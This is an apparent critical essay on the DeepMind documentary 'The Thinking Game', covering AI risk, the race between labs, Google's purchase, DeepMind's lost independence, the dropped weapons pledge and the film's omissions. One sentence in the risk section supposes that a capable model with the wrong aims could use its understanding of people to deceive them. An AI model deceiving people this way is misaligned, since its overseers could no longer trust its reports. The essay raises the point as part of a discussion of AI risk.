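Disinformation falls under misuse, and the question about keeping power belongs with misalignment. Military use is harder to classify. Access restrictions can keep a terrorist away from a dangerous model, but they do little to stop a government that buys the model lawfully from using it for war. Lost jobs are a problem even when every system works as its makers intended. The film therefore touches on dangers that better engineering would not remove, so its call for institutions matters more than its few seconds on screen suggest.

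A defence against one danger can also make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that misaligned AGI could be catastrophic but that aligned AGI would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want to do something terrible. They think alignment methods could in principle avoid this trade-off, but that many current ones plausibly make misuse more dangerous. Their remedies include better governance and methods for controlling AI systems. If they are right, it isn't enough for "our societies to be in control", as a speaker puts it at about 35 minutes, because much depends on who in those societies holds that control.

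Legg has been more explicit about the stakes outside the film. The Cognitive Revolution's *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models with Shane Legg* notes that he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. The statement, which Hassabis also signed in 2023, ranks the danger of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The podcast's host also credits Legg with the more hopeful view that alignment may become easier in important ways as models grow more sophisticated. A more capable model might better understand what people mean by happiness, for example. But a model that understands what people want won't necessarily act on it, and a capable model with the wrong aims could use that understanding to deceive them.

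In December 2025, Legg was the guest on Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, which opens with a prediction that AI will go "far beyond human intelligence". By then, how to keep power over something stronger than its makers had become a practical question for the laboratory.

Hassabis's forecasts have moved in the same direction. About 56 minutes into the film, in a conversation that seems to date from 2019, a speaker guesses that AGI needs about a dozen more big breakthroughs and hopes to see it in his lifetime. In October 2026, according to 澎湃新闻, Hassabis shortened his forecast for AGI from 3–5 years to 2–3 years. On that timetable, DeepMind and its rivals have until about 2029 to do the careful testing that people in the film call for.

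## Competition, Google and what the film leaves out

### A race with no named rivals

People in *The Thinking Game* mention an AI race three times but never name another company taking part. Less than two minutes in, someone in a news clip says "this is an AI arms race". At about 20 minutes, a speaker says AlphaGo's 2017 match against Ke Jie was China's "Sputnik moment" and launched "an AI space race". At about 61 minutes, somebody says "it really feels like we're in a race to AGI", then goes straight on to DeepMind's own prototypes.

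Nobody in the film names OpenAI, ChatGPT, Gemini, Anthropic or Microsoft. Language models come up at about 31 minutes, when a researcher explains that AlphaStar learned to predict the next *StarCraft* move much as a language model predicts the next word. At about 66 minutes, a speaker says the technology is arriving sooner than "even we 18, 24 months ago thought", but doesn't say what changed. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 would be an obvious explanation if the remark dates from 2023, but the film gives no date.

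The Sputnik passage is the film's only attempt to explain how a race began. A speaker says the Chinese government ordered the broadcast cut off as Ke Jie fell behind. The film then uses archive footage to show how the Soviet satellite frightened the United States into spending heavily on science. This sequence presents AlphaGo as the cause of the race and China as the country that reacted to it. That may be partly true, but the cut broadcast is the only Chinese reaction anyone in the film describes.

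The film mostly presents competition as a kind of sport. At about 52 minutes, a speaker explaining why DeepMind entered CASP says there is "nothing better than external competition" for testing ideas. A minute later, during an office tournament, another speaker says that Hassabis loves competition. CASP has a deadline and independent judges, and its results help every biologist, whoever wins. A race between companies to build AGI has no judges, and a company can get ahead by testing less.

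Part of that race began with one of DeepMind's investors. Almost nine minutes into the film, a speaker at a company talk introduces Elon Musk as his "favorite new person" and jokes that Musk wants to die on Mars, "but not on impact". Nobody in the film mentions that Musk went on to co-found OpenAI in 2015. Mallaby tells the story more fully in *The Infinity Machine*, a 2026 biography of Hassabis that covers the laboratory's internal conflicts and its battles with Google. *Book review*, an article about the biography on the forum LessWrong, notes that Musk often said he feared a big corporation would control AI. He also reacted strongly against Google co-founder Larry Page's view that it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity.

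According to the same article, Hassabis had hoped to manage the risks by bringing the best AI developers into a single team, but their egos got in the way. In this account, which is less flattering than the Sputnik story, the race grew partly out of distrust between people who had known each other for years, several of them connected with DeepMind.

### The sale and its promises

The film spends about two minutes on the 2014 sale to Google. DeepMind had money but not enough computing power. A man who used to have lunch with Hassabis recalls that two companies were interested, and that the question was whether any commercial buyer would give the research time. The fear was that a buyer would soon be "breathing down their necks" and asking for "some kind of commercial benefit". A newsreader then announces that Google has paid a reported £400 million.

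The founders then explain why they sold. One speaker says that DeepMind could "run independently in London", with a culture "optimized for breakthroughs", and did not have to deal with products. Its investors didn't want to sell, and the company would have been worth much more later. But there was no time to waste, and the speaker asks how many billions you would trade for another five years of life. This reasoning makes sense for somebody who wants AGI more than money. The reluctant investors still did well. JPT puts the price at $600 million and the early backers' return at 5,000 per cent.

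The film doesn't name the other company or consider whether DeepMind could have stayed independent. *Book review* says it looked doubtful that Musk could raise enough money without Peter Thiel's support, but that OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that an independent company could do so, though with difficulty. Both raised their billions after investors had seen what AI could do, so their success is weak evidence about what DeepMind could have raised in 2014.

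The film mentions three assurances about how DeepMind would operate under Google. The table compares each with what happened before and after the film's premiere in June 2024.

| Assurance | Minute | Before the premiere | After the premiere |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind would run independently | 14 | Google ended talks on greater autonomy in 2021 and merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023 | Hassabis gave up the post of chief executive in August 2026 and nobody replaced him under that title |
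| It would do pure research, not products | 14 | AlphaFold; then work on Gemini, Google's family of AI models | Gemini became central to the laboratory's work |
| The military would not use its technology for surveillance | 36 | Google adopted a company-wide pledge on weapons and surveillance in 2018 | Google removed the pledge in 2025 and signed a Pentagon deal in 2026 |

### Independence

According to JPT, Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms of the sale, under which DeepMind would operate as a separate entity from Google. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on later negotiations, in which DeepMind's managers sought more independence. They proposed several arrangements, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profit groups. Google's parent company, Alphabet, called off the talks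 in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

The Verge headlined its account of the report *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. The bid shows that the people who had negotiated the original arrangement no longer thought it was enough. It doesn't prove that Google broke its word, because DeepMind was asking for something new. The proposed ethics board could hardly be an independent check on Google.

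The merger two years later was a clearer break. The Verge's *Google's big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expected the combined group to "significantly accelerate" progress in AI. Hassabis became head of the group and gained influence over Google's AI research, but his laboratory lost much of its separation from the company.

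Three years later Hassabis gave up that position. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reports that he became chairman of Google DeepMind and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. He is a senior vice president and reports to Pichai. Film Review Daily lists him in the film's cast.

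Google and some of its employees explain the change differently. A news report carried by Euronext quotes a memo in which Pichai says the new role lets Hassabis give his "full attention" to shaping the future of AGI. Hassabis cited how close AGI was. But three DeepMind engineers, speaking anonymously, told Fortune that power was moving to Google's headquarters in California (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). One of them called the change a "small step" in a trend already under way. Google denied that power was shifting and said the laboratory would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. It is too early to tell how much influence Hassabis has lost, but the laboratory no longer has its own chief executive.

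### From research to products

Google stayed patient for longer than the man at lunch had feared it would. It covered DeepMind's large losses for years, as The Verge notes, and let a team spend several years on protein folding and then give away the predictions. The film's picture of a laboratory free to do research is therefore fair for the period up to 2020.

Google declared a "code red" in late 2022 because it feared that ChatGPT would damage its search business. The merger followed within months, and Gemini became the company's answer to OpenAI. DeepMind was now far from a laboratory that could ignore products. By August 2026, according to Nolan, Google had missed three release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro. One engineer described regularly working 60-hour weeks "because it is a race". Google kept trying to catch up and has since released Gemini 4.

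John Jumper, who leads the protein team in the film, left for Anthropic, a Google competitor, in June 2026. Nolan reports that two other AlphaFold veterans, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, went there too. Employees gave several reasons for the wider run of departures, including frustration at being behind and the hope of getting rich when rival companies went public. Google said people often move between technology companies.

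### The promise on military use

About 36 minutes into the film, an interviewer reminds Hassabis that he got Google to promise that the military would not use DeepMind's technology for surveillance. Hassabis confirms this, but when asked to say more, he gives only his general views on technology and weapons. The audience never learns whether the promise covered weapons, how long it would last or who could enforce it.

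In 2018, after a backlash against Project Maven, a defence contract, Google made a separate public pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed this language from its AI principles in February 2025, eight months after the film's premiere and nine months before the company released it on YouTube.

Nolan reports that Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified systems for any purpose the law allows. In an open letter, more than 580 of Google's employees, some of them senior researchers at DeepMind, asked Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner resigned over the deal in June after more than two years on DeepMind's safety team. His colleague Andreas Kirsch dismissed the deal's restrictions as "meaningless weasel words". OpenAI, Microsoft and others signed similar deals. After Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions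 on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

DeepMind staff in London launched a bid to form a union in May 2026, to regain some influence. Nolan traces the campaign to the removal of the pledge. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service.

The exact terms of the promise mentioned in the film are unknown, so it is not certain that Google has broken it. But Google DeepMind makes Gemini, and some surveillance is lawful. If the interviewer described the promise correctly, the Pentagon deal seems to allow what Google had ruled out, unless the restrictions are stronger than Kirsch thinks.

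### What Kohs could have included

Kohs could not have shown the removal of the pledge, the Pentagon deal or Hassabis's change of job, because they came after the premiere. But the failed bid for autonomy, the arrival of ChatGPT and the merger all happened while he was working at the laboratory. The autonomy negotiations may have been confidential at first, but newspapers had reported their failure by May 2021. The film begins around the time of the November 2023 safety summit, seven months after the merger, so Kohs was still adding recent events after the merger became public.

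Kohs also left out a founder. Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role* lists the founders as Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division. Nobody in the film says Suleyman's name. About 78 minutes in, Hassabis says everybody now realises what "Shane and I" have known for more than twenty years. Someone who knew the company only from the film would think it had two founders.

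Suleyman announced in December 2019 that he was leaving DeepMind for a policy job at Google. Mallaby's biography gives a less friendly account, according to The Wire's review of the book, *No, the People Who Are Building AI Don't Know What They Are*, which says Hassabis quietly ousted Suleyman, using a misconduct investigation as cover. The film leaves Suleyman out, though it could have included him without covering this dispute.

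The film also leaves out DeepMind's work in health, which Suleyman had led. In 2015 the Royal Free, a group of National Health Service hospitals in London, began giving DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind used them to test Streams, an app that warns doctors of acute kidney injury. Britain's data protection regulator ruled in 2017 that the hospital trust had broken the law, partly because it had not told patients enough about how it would use their records. The ruling was against the trust, not DeepMind. In 2018 DeepMind announced that Google's health division would take over the Streams team.

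This episode would have complicated the film's account of AI and medicine. At about 76 minutes, a speaker calls AlphaFold's predictions "gifts to humanity". They required nothing from patients, because the system learned from protein structures that scientists had already published. Streams also offered a medical benefit, but it depended on patients' private records, and DeepMind's owner eventually took over its team.

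A review of Mallaby's biography, also titled *The Infinity Machine* (2026), lists five of the projects and crises he builds his chapters around: the Atari breakthrough, the AlphaGo matches, the NHS data scandal, AlphaFold and the shock of ChatGPT. Kohs covers the three successes and neither of the crises. Like Kohs, Mallaby had close access to Hassabis, whom he interviewed for more than thirty hours. Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026) adds that he also drew on Hassabis's estranged co-founder, his rivals and academic pioneers who now fear for human survival. Close access to Hassabis therefore doesn't explain the omissions. Length explains some of them, because a book has room for far more than a film of under 90 minutes. Google's ownership of the film may explain others, but there is no evidence that the company asked for cuts.

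### The reviews

Reviewers disagreed about how much this matters. The Guardian thought the film had a flavour of "corporate video" and left out some dimensions of the story. Next Best Picture likened it to an advertisement. But Stimpson, in Film Review Daily, judged it an honest account that "never descends to being propagandist", even though Hassabis plainly believes in AGI. The Reviews Hub took a middle position, calling it "ultimately a celebratory film" with muted warnings.

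City AM's *This future of AI is examined in this exciting new movie* comes closest to addressing the promises. Its reviewer thinks the film gives critics enough time, and identifies the speaker who warns about gunpowder as the writer Kenneth Cukier. The reviewer finds Hassabis sincere but "somewhat too trusting of his benefactors", and says Google's future role remains to be seen. Part of that role was already known when the film reached British cinemas in March 2025, since the merger was almost two years old and Google had removed its pledge the month before.

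Stimpson defends the film by saying that it looks back on research and isn't meant as a debate, which is a good answer to complaints that it leaves out OpenAI and the Chinese companies. A portrait of a laboratory doesn't have to survey its field, and coverage of competing chatbots would add little to a film about protein folding.

The defence works less well for DeepMind's own history. Kohs chose to include the fear that a buyer would demand products, the assurance of independence and the promise on surveillance, so he could also have told the audience what had happened by 2024. A few sentences on the merger would have been enough. Stimpson can still be right that the film is honest in what it shows, but viewers who hear only that DeepMind could run independently will reasonably assume that it still did.
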